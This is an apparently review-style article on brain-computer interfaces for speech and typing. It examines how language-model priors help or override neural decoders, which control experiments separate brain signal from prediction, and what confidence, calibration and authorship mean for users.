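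The researchers tested Ann's system on 26 words missing from its training vocabulary, such as "Alpha" and "Bravo", to check whether it was only repeating what it had learned. Gopala Anumanchipalli, who helped lead the study, said it did well. The system can therefore build new words from sounds, although a test of isolated words is little evidence of how well it decodes rare words in ordinary sentences.

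The researchers also report that the streaming voice was as accurate as their earlier system, which had to wait for the whole sentence. Correcting whole sentences may still be useful, however. The earlier system's text had a word error rate of 25.5% with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, according to the review that lists it. T15's text decoder makes far fewer errors with a vocabulary more than a hundred times as large, so a streaming voice would have to be much more accurate to match it.

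Ann told the researchers the streaming voice gave her more control than the earlier text-to-speech method. Anumanchipalli said hearing her own voice almost immediately increased Ann's sense of embodiment, the feeling that the voice was part of her. A delay can therefore matter to a user even if it has little effect on words per minute.

### What determines words per minute

In a speech BCI, the main limit on words per minute is how fast the person attempts to speak. T15's rate rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute when he stopped trying to make sound and only moved his face, which he found less tiring. Card and colleagues link the increase to this change, not to a new language model.

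The faster strategy made decoding harder. When T15 repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of words right at 30.6 words per minute with sound, and 96.5% at 49.7 words per minute without sound. By repairing some of the extra mistakes, a language model may make a faster way of speaking practical. It is hard to say how much speed this adds, because the comparison changed T15's way of speaking and not the language model.

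The measured speed also depends on when timing stops. If it stops when T15 finishes speaking, his average sentence of 10.7 words takes 11.5 seconds, or 56 words per minute. Including the 1.2 seconds of finalisation lowers this to about 51. Including time spent correcting or rating the sentence would lower it further.

A language model could directly raise the rate only by supplying words that the user has not yet attempted. The speech decoders here use the language model only to interpret words that the user has already tried to say, so the user still has to attempt every word.

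### Spellers, where prediction saves time

Predicting words saves time when the user has to select letters one by one. *ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) added GPT-3.5 to a P300 speller. Each key can take many flashes to select, so skipping even a few letters saves a noticeable amount of time.

ChatBCI shows a grid of 40 keys: 26 letters, four editing keys and ten words suggested by GPT-3.5. After each selection, the program sends the unfinished text to GPT-3.5 over the internet and requests up to ten candidates for the next word. After "I would", for example, one suggestion is "like", and selecting it adds four letters and a space in one step instead of five. If the last word is incomplete, the model suggests ways to finish it.

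The suggestions add very little to the time each selection takes. ChatBCI's grid of five rows and eight columns needs 13 flashes to go through once, compared with 12 for a classic speller with six rows and six columns.

Seven volunteers first wrote a sentence of their own and then copied it with the speller. Compared with spelling letter by letter, ChatBCI reduced the number of selections by 53.22% and the time by 62.14%. The information transfer rate, which accounts for the speed and accuracy of selections, rose by 198.96%.

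Time fell by more than the number of selections did, so the gain did not come only from making fewer selections. If both averages come from the same comparison, each selection was also about a fifth faster. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to other differences between the spellers rather than to GPT-3.5.

The volunteers then improvised a sentence using the suggestions. They needed 80.68% fewer selections than there were characters to type, or about one selection for every five characters. An English word with its space averages five or six characters, so they were mostly selecting whole words. They typed 8.53 characters per minute, which Hong and colleagues describe as a record.

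That is still less than two words per minute, compared with T15's 56. The two averages imply that each selection took roughly 36 seconds, including any time the volunteers spent deciding what to write. A one-second delay while GPT-3.5 responds would hardly matter at that pace, but a one-second delay after every word would halve the speed of T15, who attempts about one word per second.

Much simpler language models had already made spellers faster. Hong and colleagues list a study in which a commercial word-prediction program cut the time for a ten-word sentence by 38%, from 20.20 to 12.43 minutes. In another, a dictionary cut the time per word by 43%, from 2.9 to 1.66 minutes. ChatBCI's 62% reduction is larger, but the studies used different people, text and equipment, so the difference does not measure what an LLM adds. Hong and colleagues think GPT-3.5's main advantage is that it can suggest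 the next word before the user types any of its letters, which most of the older systems could not do.

In a speller, a suggested word enters the text only if the user selects it, so a wrong suggestion does no harm if the user ignores it. A speech decoder can insert a wrong word without the user's approval. A speller's suggestions can still influence what people write. In the improvised task, the volunteers had no set sentence to copy, so some of the 80.68% may come from choosing sentences that the suggestions made easy. The copying task is better evidence of how much time prediction saves someone who already knows what they want to say.

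## Experiments that separate brain signal from language prediction

A log of a ChatBCI user's selections shows which words came from GPT-3.5. A speech decoder's finished sentence doesn't show whether the neural evidence or the language prior determined its wording, so researchers rerun the decoder with one of these sources removed, scrambled or given a different weight.

Many of these experiments use MEG or electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Both signals are much weaker than those from implants, so a language model can have more influence on the output.

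### Five versions of the same test

In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones ran a nearly complete set of controls on one system. They used MEG recordings of a volunteer listening to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences. They cut out the responses to single words and arranged them into 100 short requests a hospital patient might make, such as "Can you wash my face?" For each word, the decoder received five responses from different moments in the recordings and chose among 92 words. It was also given the number of words in the sentence. The language prior came from Qwen3, an LLM with eight billion parameters.

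| What the decoder used | WER | What the test can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 73.8% | – (the baseline for the combined system) |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% | That the recordings contain no information about the words |
| Both | 36.6% | That either source explains the result by itself |
| LLM and random noise | 97.1% | That the output would be the same whatever the input |
| LLM and shuffled brain scores | 88.3% | That any realistic brain activity would do |

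The LLM-alone test is the easiest to leave out, but without it, combining a decoder with an LLM can look successful when it isn't. An earlier MEG decoder, tested on the same sentences with one response per word, got 98.9% of words wrong by itself and 77.3% wrong with the LLM. The LLM alone got 73.8% wrong, so adding the brain scores made its output slightly worse.

For the noise test, the researchers generated noise with the same average and variance as real MEG at each sensor and moment. The system did worse with this noise than the LLM did alone, because the neural network still produces scores from noise, and those scores push the LLM towards wrong words. With real recordings, the system did 60 points better than with noise but only 37 points better than the LLM alone, so a large drop in performance on noise is only weak evidence that a decoder relies on the brain signal.

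Shuffling is a stricter control than noise because it keeps real brain scores but assigns them to the wrong words. It gave a lower error rate than noise, probably because shuffled scores still favour words that occur often in these sentences, such as "can" and "you".

### Dividing the credit

A brain signal and an LLM that each get about three quarters of the words wrong can do much better together if they make different mistakes. For example, if each narrows a word down to five candidates, only one may be on both lists. In this test, the recordings were most useful for verbs, and the LLM helped a lot with function words such as "the" and "of".

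This overlap means that no single percentage describes how much of the output came from the brain. Choosing at random among 92 words would give an error rate of about 99%. If the recordings are added first, they account for 25 points of the reduction in error and the LLM accounts for 38. If the LLM is added first, it accounts for 25 points and the recordings account for 37. Any published "neural share" therefore depends on a convention such as this ordering.

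The LLM's contribution also depends on how the situation is described in its prompt. The original description was of a patient making a short request to hospital staff. When the researchers replaced it with the single word "Sentence", the LLM alone got 97.3% of words wrong and the combined system 55.2%. The brain recordings were the same, so the correct description accounts for the difference of nearly 19 points in the combined system's error rate. That description would probably help less if a patient wanted to talk about football, and could make the LLM favour the wrong words. The researchers also wrote the test sentences with help from another LLM, GPT-6 Astra, which may have made them easier for Qwen3 to predict than real patients' requests.

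### Changing the language weight

Varying the language weight, β, tests settings between and beyond the two compared when the language model is switched on and off. Jayalath and Parker Jones changed only this weight and kept the recordings and the LLM fixed.

| β | WER |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3% |
| 0.25 | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 47.7% |
| 2 | 59.7% |

A small language model weight removed most of the avoidable errors, but raising the weight, β, from 0.5 to 2 added 23 wrong words per hundred. Since nothing else changed, the stronger prior must have replaced at least 23 words per hundred that the system got right from the same recordings at the lower weight, and more if it also corrected some errors.

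The best weight fell as the neural evidence improved. On a separate set of 50 sentences, it was 1.5 when the decoder had one response per word, 1 with two, and 0.5 with three or more.

Maghsoudi and colleagues compared listened with imagined speech and found the same pattern regardless of how many candidate words the neural decoder proposed. They weighted the rescaled scores using α, which ranges from 0 (brain scores only) to 1 (GPT-2 scores only).

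At the two ends of the sweep, ranking the candidates by brain scores alone worked better than ranking them by GPT-2 alone for listened speech, but worse for imagined speech. The researchers also compared the combined system with a baseline in which GPT-2 wrote the text without any MEG. The combined system beat this baseline at every α for listened speech. For imagined speech it did so only in a range around the best α, and outside that range the brain recordings gave no overall benefit.

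The neural decoder can itself favor certain words regardless of the brain signal. One version, trained only to match GPT-2's internal representations of words, scored above chance on an input of all zeros because it had learned to guess frequent words. Training it to match the sound of the words as well removed this effect. In the same study, a decoder trained on recordings paired with the wrong words still identified about 4% of the words, compared with 14% for the real decoder on listened speech and 7% on imagined speech. More than half of the imagined-speech accuracy was therefore possible without a correct link between brain activity and words.

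In a further test, GPT-2 received the true preceding words. Accuracy kept rising until α was close to 1, and the results for listened and imagined speech became nearly equal. With the correct context, GPT-2 can predict the words with little help from the recordings, so this set-up can hide the brain's contribution.

### Accuracy that needs no brain signal

Teacher forcing means giving a model the correct preceding words during a test. It was common in studies that tried to decode from EEG what people were reading. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a 2026 evaluation by Jo and colleagues, who tested several such systems on EEG and on noise, both with and without teacher forcing. The scores for noise were comparable to those for EEG.

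The choice of measure can hide the same problem. The survey also reports a comparison in which the models wrote without help on unseen sentences. The system whose output shared the most words with the correct text identified the right sentence among 24 only 4.17% of the time, which is exactly chance. Another system had less word overlap but identified the right sentence 16.24% of the time. A language model can score well on overlap by using common words, even without any information about the particular sentence.

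Information can also leak into a decoder through the way researchers cut up a recording. In d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, the decoder received three seconds of signal from the start of each word a person heard or read. Processing all the words of a sentence together, instead of one at a time, improved accuracy by an average of 50%. Some of this gain may reflect the brain's response to context, but some could come from information leaked by the way the recording was cut.

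Jayalath and Parker Jones found a simpler explanation. Most words are much shorter than the three-second stretches of signal, so neighbouring stretches share about 90% of their samples. A network can line up the shared part to estimate the time between two words, which is roughly how long the first one lasted. Duration is a good clue to a word's identity, because "the" is shorter than most words.

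One experiment replaced the MEG recording with an artificial signal unrelated to the speech, but still cut it at the points where each word actually began. The decoder had to pick each word from the 50 most frequent, so guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEG, words processed together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, words processed together | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
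| MEG, words processed one at a time | 9.5% |
| Separate artificial signal for each word | 5.8% |

Nearly all of the gain from processing words together could be reproduced without brain signals. The result held for 32 other volunteers and on two other sets of recordings. The original study's results also fit the explanation that the gain came from differences in word duration. Processing words together helped in all of its nine datasets except the two that showed every word for the same length of time.

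Comparing results with and without a language model would count this shortcut as neural evidence, although it is neither neural evidence nor a language prior. The shortcut also made the language model less useful. The original study's decoder was the one that added nothing to the LLM on the hospital sentences. Those sentences consisted of separately recorded words, so they lacked the timing clue, and retraining the decoder without overlapping signals hardly helped. A smaller network that processed one word at a time gained far more from the same LLM.

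### Context that comes from the brain

*What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar leak. In one common set-up, recordings differ in length from sentence to sentence. When the researchers replaced the MEG recordings with noise of the same length, the system still picked the right next token 66.3% of the time, because the length helped to identify the sentence.

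The researchers then used a task that was easier to check. The system received three seconds of MEG and had to find the matching audio clip among 1,464. Every recording had the same length, and no clip appeared in both training and testing. The system scored close to chance when given noise and was right 44% of the time when given real MEG. In 95.7% of its errors, it chose a clip from the wrong sentence. Limiting the choice to clips from the right sentence raised accuracy to 88%.

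The researchers used this finding to add context. For each group of recordings from one sentence, their method adds up the evidence for every possible sentence and raises the scores of clips from the best-supported ones. Accuracy rose from 44% to 52%, and from 22% to 29% on a Dutch dataset.

The extra evidence came from brain activity at other moments in the same sentence. No language model was involved, although "context" usually suggests one. The effect collapsed when the researchers grouped recordings at random. It also disappeared when they weakened the MEG signal, and in EEG recordings where single clips were hardly decodable, so pooling could not create evidence that the recordings lacked.

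The 8-point gain would be hard to reproduce in conversation, because the method requires a list of possible sentences and information about which recordings belong together. But the gain shows that a decoder can use context without overriding the brain signal. A network that processes a whole sentence may be collecting neural evidence, learning which words usually follow each other, or both.

### What the language stage adds to Brain2Qwerty

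Brain2Qwerty, a system from Meta, also combines brain signals with language prediction, so its accuracy alone does not show how much each contributes. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 healthy volunteers to memorise short Spanish sentences and type them without seeing the letters, while MEG or EEG recorded their brain activity. In the decoder, a convolutional network analyses half a second of signal around each keystroke, a transformer combines the results for the whole sentence, and a language model corrects the letters. This simple language model predicts each letter from counts of short letter sequences in Spanish Wikipedia.

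The preprint reports character error rates of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the rates in the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* are 29% and 65%.

Lévy and colleagues removed the stages one by one and found that the language model significantly lowered the error rate for both kinds of recording. We can estimate the size of the effect for MEG from another of their analyses, which gives separate error rates for correctly typed keys and for mistyped keys, which were 3.9% of the total. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives an error rate of about 53% for the first stage and 39% for the first two, compared with 32% for the full system. By this estimate, the transformer lowers the error rate by about 14 percentage points and the language model by about 7. These figures are rough because the 32% is an average over sentences, while the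 other two rates are averages over keys.

In one example, the volunteer was typing "el beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). The first stage produced "el gefedisio suiera noa riestii", the transformer improved this to "el geneficon cupera los riesgoo", and the language model produced the correct sentence.

Some of the transformer's 14 points may also come from patterns it learned in Spanish. It processes the whole sentence and was trained on many repetitions of about 100 different sentences, so it could have learned which letters tend to go together. Even without the language model, the system decoded frequent words better than rare ones, and it got 68% of characters wrong in words that were missing from the training set. It may have had too few examples of the rarer letters, or it may have learned to favor familiar words. Removing the language model does not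 distinguish between these explanations.

There is good evidence that Brain2Qwerty uses brain activity. Its wrong letters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard, as one would expect if it detects finger movements. Jayalath and Parker Jones also gave it an artificial signal cut at the true keystroke times. Its accuracy on this signal, averaged over the possible characters, was 6.8%, compared with 34.9% for real MEG and 3.45% for guessing. Timing therefore explains little of its performance.

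The language model sometimes corrected the typist's errors as well as the decoder's. In another attempt at the same sentence, a volunteer with a hand in the wrong position typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", and the system produced the intended sentence. The volunteer wanted this correction toward the usual spelling, but the same process could change an unusual name that someone had typed correctly.

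A second version of the system does not need keystroke times and uses a fine-tuned LLM. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each and report a word error rate of 39% in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. They credit the LLM, a learned method of detecting keystrokes, and AI agents that improved the program's code. The 39% reflects all three, along with far more data per person, so it does not measure how much the LLM added.

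### Letter selections by people with ALS

The MEG studies tested healthy volunteers. Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarises a preprint by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues that measured the language model's influence for people with ALS. The researchers took 3,373 selections that 47 people had made with a P300 speller and decoded them again with 25 language priors, ranging from 5-gram models to an LLM with 46.7 billion parameters.

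They estimated the neural share of the output at 91.4% (95% confidence interval 89.6% to 93.4%). The language prior accounted for the other 8.6% of what the summary calls "posterior displacement". The summary gives no formula, but the term suggests a calculation that starts with every character equally likely. The prior and the brain signal would each move the probabilities from there, and the neural share would be the part of that movement due to the brain signal.

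Suppose the brain signal favours "T" over its closest rival by 1,000 to 1 and the language model favours it by 2 to 1. In natural logarithms, the brain signal contributes 6.9 and the language model 0.7, so the neural share is about 0.91.

The prior's median contribution was 2.9%, about a third of the mean, so it had little influence in most cases and much more in a minority. The choice among 21 neural language models made little difference to the results for this kind of speller.

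In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose the right character when the brain signal alone would have been wrong. That is about 150 selections if the percentage is of all selections. The summary doesn't report how often the prior caused an error when the brain signal alone would have been right, so the net benefit is unknown.

Overrides may not be rare even with a neural share of 0.914. The share is an average that includes many easy selections, in which the brain signal was overwhelming, whereas overrides happen in close cases. Yesil Science warns that overrides could affect rare or very personal words, but reports no separate results for such words.

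### How much of this applies to implants

The MEG studies are a poor guide to how much a language model contributes in implants, because the signals are so different. The MEG decoder alone got 74% of words wrong, even with five responses per word and only 92 words to choose from. The phoneme decoder in *iPhoneme* got about 27% of T15's words wrong from a single attempt at each sentence. d'Ascoli and colleagues make a similar comparison for a 50-word vocabulary, with an accuracy of 20% for their decoder and 39.5% for an earlier implant. Some of the 20% probably came from word timing, so the real gap may be wider.

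In speech recognition, too, the best weight on the language model is lower when the signal is clearer, which makes this link more likely to hold for implants.

The timing shortcut should not affect the decoders for T12 and T15 in the same way, because they have to find the words in a continuous recording without known word onsets. A decoder that writes text directly could still learn that a short recording usually contains a short sentence. Recording length is a legitimate clue, since the user determines how long an attempt lasts, but it is not evidence of which words the user meant. A noise test for such a decoder should therefore keep the original length.

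Results from letter spellers are hard to convert into results for speech. A P300 speller can collect evidence over several rounds of flashes before it chooses one character, whereas a speech decoder usually gets one attempt at a whole sentence. A small effect on letters is also a larger effect on words. If a prior changes 4.4% of letters, and the letters are independent, it changes at least one letter in about 20% of five-letter words.

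At least one implant study has run some of the same controls. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, Metzger, Liu and colleagues replaced the neural classifier's output for 150 spelled sentences with random letter probabilities but kept the search and the language model. The results were significantly worse than with the real system, so the vocabulary and the language model could not have produced the sentences by themselves.

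They also added the stages one at a time. The classifier alone had a median character error rate of 35.1%. Its median word error rate was 100%, but this is a poor measure of the signal because the output had no spaces at this stage. Limiting the output to words in the vocabulary reduced errors significantly but could produce nonsense, such as "Do no tooth at again" for "Do not do that again". Adding the language model lowered the character error rate to 6.13% and the word error rate to 10.53%.

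These tests include no run of the language model alone, no shuffled recordings and no sweep of β. Random letter probabilities do not replace a test of the language model alone, because they can mislead a search in the same way as noise. The replays of T12's and T15's recordings cover other parts of the list: Khanday and colleagues left out the language model, Cinà varied the rescorer's weight, and Olak and colleagues ranked the neural decoder's candidates by LLM score alone.

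For an implant with a large vocabulary, the language model alone would probably have a word error rate close to 100%, since Qwen3's was 97% with only 92 words to choose from and no information about the situation. Beating that rate would be weak evidence about how often the model overrides the user's brain signal. To count overrides, researchers need to decode each recording with and without the language prior, compare the two outputs word by word, and separately count the words that the prior corrected and those it made wrong.

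## Fluent errors and misplaced confidence

A language prior changes both how many mistakes a decoder makes and what they look like. The letter decoder that Khanday and colleagues built has no language model, so a reader can see where it went wrong from misspellings such as "cuntrry". A decoder with a language model usually produces real words in a plausible order, even when they are the wrong words. One sentence that Card and colleagues list from T15's home use is "thank you and i will have this later". T15 marked one word of it as wrong, but a reader cannot tell which one from the sentence alone.

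Users know what they meant to say and can catch a decoding error on the screen, but a listener has only the decoded sentence to go on. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that people may be able to recover the meaning when a decoder confuses similar sounds, but a plausible word with a different meaning can affect the user's agency and safety.

Names are one risk. Suppose a user tries to say "Ask Elin to come". The language prior favours "Ellen", which differs by one vowel and is far more common, so the wrong person gets called. Negation is another risk. "I can't feel my left hand" and "I can feel my left hand" differ only by a T, and both are ordinary English, so a language model can do little to tell them apart if the signal for the T is weak. Khajehnejad and colleagues add passwords, jokes, poetry and switching between languages to the list. These risks follow from how the prior works,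 but none of the studies discussed here reports separate error rates for names or negatives.

The closest measurement comes from the MEG decoder for hospital requests. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* compares how often the combined system got each of its 92 words right with several properties of those words. Accuracy was most closely related to the probability the LLM assigned to the word, given the correct words before it (a correlation of 0.42). It was barely related to the word's frequency in the training recordings (0.09) or to how different the word sounded from the others (−0.02). The LLM's probability explains only about 18% of the variation between words, but the result fits the expectation that the system gets surprising words wrong most often.

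### Errors on common and rare words

An average error rate can hide large differences between words. Huang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems*, compared a brain-to-text decoder with three speech recognisers. The brain decoder had a word error rate of 4.2% after training on 19,000 sentences from one person. Wav2Vec2, one of the recognisers, had a rate of 15.85% after training on 500,000 sentences from many speakers.

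Huang and colleagues first needed a reliable way to tell which word had gone wrong. In one of their examples, "They worked to straighten out the misunderstanding" came out as "They worked street out the misunderstanding". The usual method compares whole words and can match "street" with "to", leaving "straighten" missing. The researchers instead compare the letters first, which still counts two errors but matches "street" with "straighten" and leaves "to" missing.

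The researchers then measured four things for each word: how often the system got it right, how many letters changed, how far the meaning moved, and how well a language model could recover the word from its context. All four systems did much worse on infrequent and rare words than on frequent ones. Mistakes on infrequent words also changed the meaning more. In "The car was covered in snow", for example, changing "was" to "as" leaves the sentence easy to understand, but changing "covered" to "come over" does not. Newer network designs and pretraining lowered the overall error rate but left a substantial gap between frequent and infrequent words.

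*The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* (2025), from the same research group, reports three times the error rate for infrequent words as for frequent ones. It defines infrequent words as those with less than a 10% probability in a sentence. If this means words that appear in fewer than one sentence in ten, the infrequent words include almost every noun, verb and name, and so carry most of the message, while the frequent words are mostly ones like "the" and "I".

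Huang and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the training sentences, in which a few words occur very often and most occur rarely, so the gap does not prove that the language model is at fault. *The Hidden Limitations of CTC* compares a simple network that processes each moment separately with a recurrent network that also uses earlier moments. The recurrent network did better by 5.17% on speech and 7.26% on handwriting, mainly because it decoded frequent words better. For Brain2Qwerty, the typing decoder, Lévy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between a letter's frequency and how accurately the system decoded it.

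A rare word can be at a disadvantage for two reasons. The neural decoder has been trained on few examples of it, so the neural evidence is weaker, and the language model gives it a low probability. Lowering the language weight, β, reduces only the second disadvantage.

### Overconfident neural decoders

A language model is most useful where the brain signal is ambiguous. The formula works this way only if the neural decoder's probabilities show where the ambiguity is. According to *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), also from Huang's group, the widely used decoders trained with CTC do this badly, because they give high probabilities to their first choices even when those are wrong.

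The study uses two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Resolution is how well the probabilities distinguish easy cases from hard ones. A decoder that always assigned its first choice a probability of 80% and was right 80% of the time would have perfect calibration but no resolution, so its confidence would be useless for finding errors.

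CTC encourages overconfidence because the network has to work out when each phoneme occurred as well as which phoneme it was. It tends to settle the timing by giving a phoneme nearly all the probability at a single time step and predicting blanks at the steps around it. *The Hidden Limitations of CTC* reports that phoneme predictions lasted only one step, 40 or 80 milliseconds. Phonemes last about 100 milliseconds at 120 words per minute, and longer for BCI users, who speak at about a quarter to half that speed. Once blanks dominate the surrounding steps, training hardly changes them, so the network stops learning from much of the phoneme's brain activity.

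The more confident the decoder is in a mistake, the larger β must be to correct it. In the invented ice-cream example, the decoder favoured an N over the intended M by only 3 to 1, so even a small β corrected the mistake. If it had favoured the N by 1,000 to 1, β would have had to exceed 0.5. A β that large would turn "wry" into "right" in the other invented example.

An experiment in *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* (2025) isolates the effect of the neural decoder's confidence. The researchers kept the decoder's predicted sequence the same and changed only the probabilities around it. The decoder's own accuracy was therefore unchanged, but better-calibrated probabilities substantially improved the results with a language model. The researchers used the correct answers to adjust the probabilities, so the experiment shows how much good calibration would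 help but not whether a decoder can achieve it.

*Probabilistic Co-Control* repeats this kind of test and explains the gain. Less extreme probabilities make the search produce more varied candidate sentences, which gives the language model better alternatives to choose from. The paper also proposes a training method that separates timing from identification. The first stage estimates when each phoneme occurred. The second trains the network to identify the phonemes at those times, using cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right label a low probability. This method made the probabilities significantly more reliable without reducing accuracy.

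Reliable neural probabilities could also help to detect errors, as long as the system keeps them after it has added the language score.

### How a prior can make errors look certain

Zhang and Liu studied what happens when a system measures confidence only after combining the scores. They used the MEG task of matching recordings to audio clips. As in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, their main prior comes from brain activity rather than a language model. It favours clips from the sentence that the preceding recordings best support. This increased accuracy from 44% to 59%.

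One measure of confidence is the margin, the gap between the combined scores of the top two candidates. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds between the two, so a margin of 0 is a tie and a margin of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

Consider a case in which the neural decoder's first choice is wrong. Let $G$ be the number of points by which the correct clip trails the leader, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between any two of the prior's scores. To correct the error, the prior first has to close the gap $G$. Only what is left can become a lead, so the margin $m$ of a corrected error has an upper limit:

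$$m \le \beta\Delta - G$$

For example, suppose $\beta\Delta$ is 5. A clip that starts 1 point behind can win by up to 4 points (55 to 1), while one that starts 4.5 points behind can win by at most half a point (1.6 to 1). When the error remains, the two highest-scoring clips can both be wrong. If they start level and the prior strongly favours one, its lead can grow to 5 points (about 150 to 1) because there was no gap to close.

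Zhang and Liu give real cases of each kind. In one, the prior moved the correct clip from 22nd place to first, but by a margin of only 0.61, or less than 2 to 1. In another, the prior raised the correct clip from 40th place to seventh, so the answer was still wrong, but its margin grew from 0.07 to 3.54, or about 34 to 1. In an override, the prior moved the correct clip from a narrow first place to second, and the wrong answer then led by about 11 to 1.

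To see how common this pattern is, the researchers grouped the neural decoder's errors by the correct clip's starting rank. Within each group, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen corrected error had a larger margin than a randomly chosen uncorrected one. A value of 0.5 means the margin is no better than chance at telling the two apart, and a lower value means uncorrected errors tend to have larger margins.

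| Starting rank of the correct clip | Margin of the combined scores | Margin of the prior's own scores | Uncorrected errors with the correct clip in second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 75% |
| 4–5 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 41% |
| 6–10 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 26% |
| 11–20 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 10% |
| 21–50 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 2% |

The last column explains much of the fall from 0.70 to 0.39. When the correct clip initially ranks near the top and the error remains, the margin is usually the wrong answer's lead over the right one, whereas for a correct clip that starts far down, it is nearly always the gap between two wrong answers.

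Errors of the second kind are common. Across three separately trained decoders, the correct clip started below 20th place in 41,508 cases, and the prior corrected only 179 of them. The other 41,329 made up 46.6% of all remaining errors. An overall score does not reveal this problem, because the margin distinguished right answers from wrong ones quite well (0.87) when predictions that were right from the start were included. Recalibrating the margin does not help, because it leaves the order of the values unchanged.

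A larger β lets the prior close wider gaps, which moves the reversal further down the ranking. But the most accurate β may still give misleading margins. When the LLM saw the true preceding words, the most accurate β gave useful margins only when the correct clip started in the top ten. Doubling β made the margin useful at every rank tested but lowered accuracy. When the LLM saw the decoder's own guesses instead, the most accurate β did not give a useful margin at any rank.

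The researchers address this by keeping the neural scores and the prior's scores and reading them separately. In the table, the prior's margin distinguishes corrected from uncorrected errors well at every starting rank. They used this information in a system that returns a shortlist of clips, or nothing if it is too uncertain. They compared versions at the point where 92% of the shortlists contained the correct clip. The system returned a shortlist for 56.7% of the recordings when it used only the combined margin. More detailed measures of the combined scores raised this to 66.6%, adding the neural scores raised it to 72.5%, and adding the prior's scores raised it to 74.5%.

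These answers were shortlists of about five clips on average. In another test, the full system gave shortlists for 38% of the hardest recordings, whose correct clip was initially ranked 21st to 50th. Only about half of those shortlists contained the correct clip.

The limit on a corrected error's margin applies to any decoder that adds the two scores, including those for T12 and T15, but its practical importance for implants is uncertain. The limit alone proved 16 of the 21 reversals with the main prior, but only 1 of 29 with the LLM that saw the true words. The LLM's own margin was also a weaker guide, with values between 0.57 and 0.76. An implant's clearer signal should leave fewer correct answers so far down the ranking, and its search may drop any that remain there.

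### Agency and authorship

If a decoder produces a fluent, confident sentence that the user did not intend, it is unclear in what sense the sentence is the user's own. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (2020) compares speech BCIs with predictive text on a phone. A person who is texting sees the words appear, can often choose whether to accept a suggestion, can reverse a correction, and still has to send the message as a separate step. The paper argues that a speech BCI user has much less control. If the system speaks its best guess immediately, the user has no chance to check a draft, and the listener will mistake an override for the user's own words.

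Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that an AI system that chooses the tone, paraphrases or predicts what comes next is a co-author, and that developers should describe its output as "co-expression" rather than transcription. When a wrong sentence causes harm, the user, clinicians, developers and institutions may share responsibility.

How far this applies depends on what the language model does. A model that chooses "their" over "there" does little of the writing. An LLM that rewrites several candidate sentences into a new one does much more, especially if it can add words that no candidate contained.

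One reply is that users choose this help and can correct it. The alternatives also have limits. Before T15 began using the BCI for all his communication with the researchers, he relied on a head-controlled mouse or a skilled interpreter. An interpreter of unclear speech also has to guess from context. Users also do not always want the system to follow the brain signal exactly. For example, Brain2Qwerty corrected volunteers' typing mistakes.

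This reply is strongest when the user sees the text before anyone else hears it. In the 2024 version of T15's system, according to Card and colleagues, the computer spoke each decoded sentence when it ended. By 2026, speaking aloud was optional, so the user could check the decoded text before deciding whether to have it spoken. That answers much of the objection based on predictive text.

Choosing to use a system does not mean approving every word it produces. Corrections take effort, and T15 left about a quarter of his sentences at "mostly correct". That is his choice, but a listener may not know which errors he left in. A user might also start to avoid names and jokes that the decoder usually gets wrong, and this would not appear in a record of corrections.

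### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

T15 already uses two of the proposed remedies at home. He confirms a sentence before the computer speaks it, and he spells words out. Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues developed his interface with him over 22 months (*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, 2026). He ends a sentence by selecting "Done" or waiting six seconds. The screen shows the latest sentence with options to play it aloud, type it into his computer or switch to spelling mode.

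Asking the user to confirm each sentence before it is spoken can stop a fluent error from reaching the listener, provided the user reads the sentence carefully. It also adds a step to every spoken turn and cannot work with a streaming voice. Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest requiring confirmation only when confidence is low or the message could have serious consequences. But if the system measures confidence from the combined scores of the decoder and the language model, a sentence that overrides the brain signal could score well ahead of the alternatives and pass without a check.

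Spelling is practical for single words but too slow for whole conversations. Peracha and colleagues show that one person could use both features in daily life. They did not compare the interface with and without each feature, so their study does not show how many overrides either one prevents.

Researchers have tested an adjustable β only in simulations and on replayed recordings, not as a control for the user. A user could turn β down before saying an unusual name and back up for ordinary conversation, but would need to know in advance which sentences are likely to cause errors.

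Showing the user alternatives is promising because the right sentence is usually on the candidate list, as Cinà found by replaying T15's recordings. But reading several nearly identical sentences takes time, so an interface would need to show alternatives only for doubtful words, which again requires a reliable measure of confidence. Zhang and Liu tested shortlists offline, without a user choosing from them.

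A system can also withhold an answer when it is uncertain. Kim, Ko and Lee (2025) took this approach in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, combining several neural networks to recognise spoken commands. One of their measures of uncertainty is the margin between the two best choices. For commands, no response is often safer than a wrong one. In conversation, frequent silence would defeat the purpose of the device, so asking the user to repeat or spell a word would probably work better.

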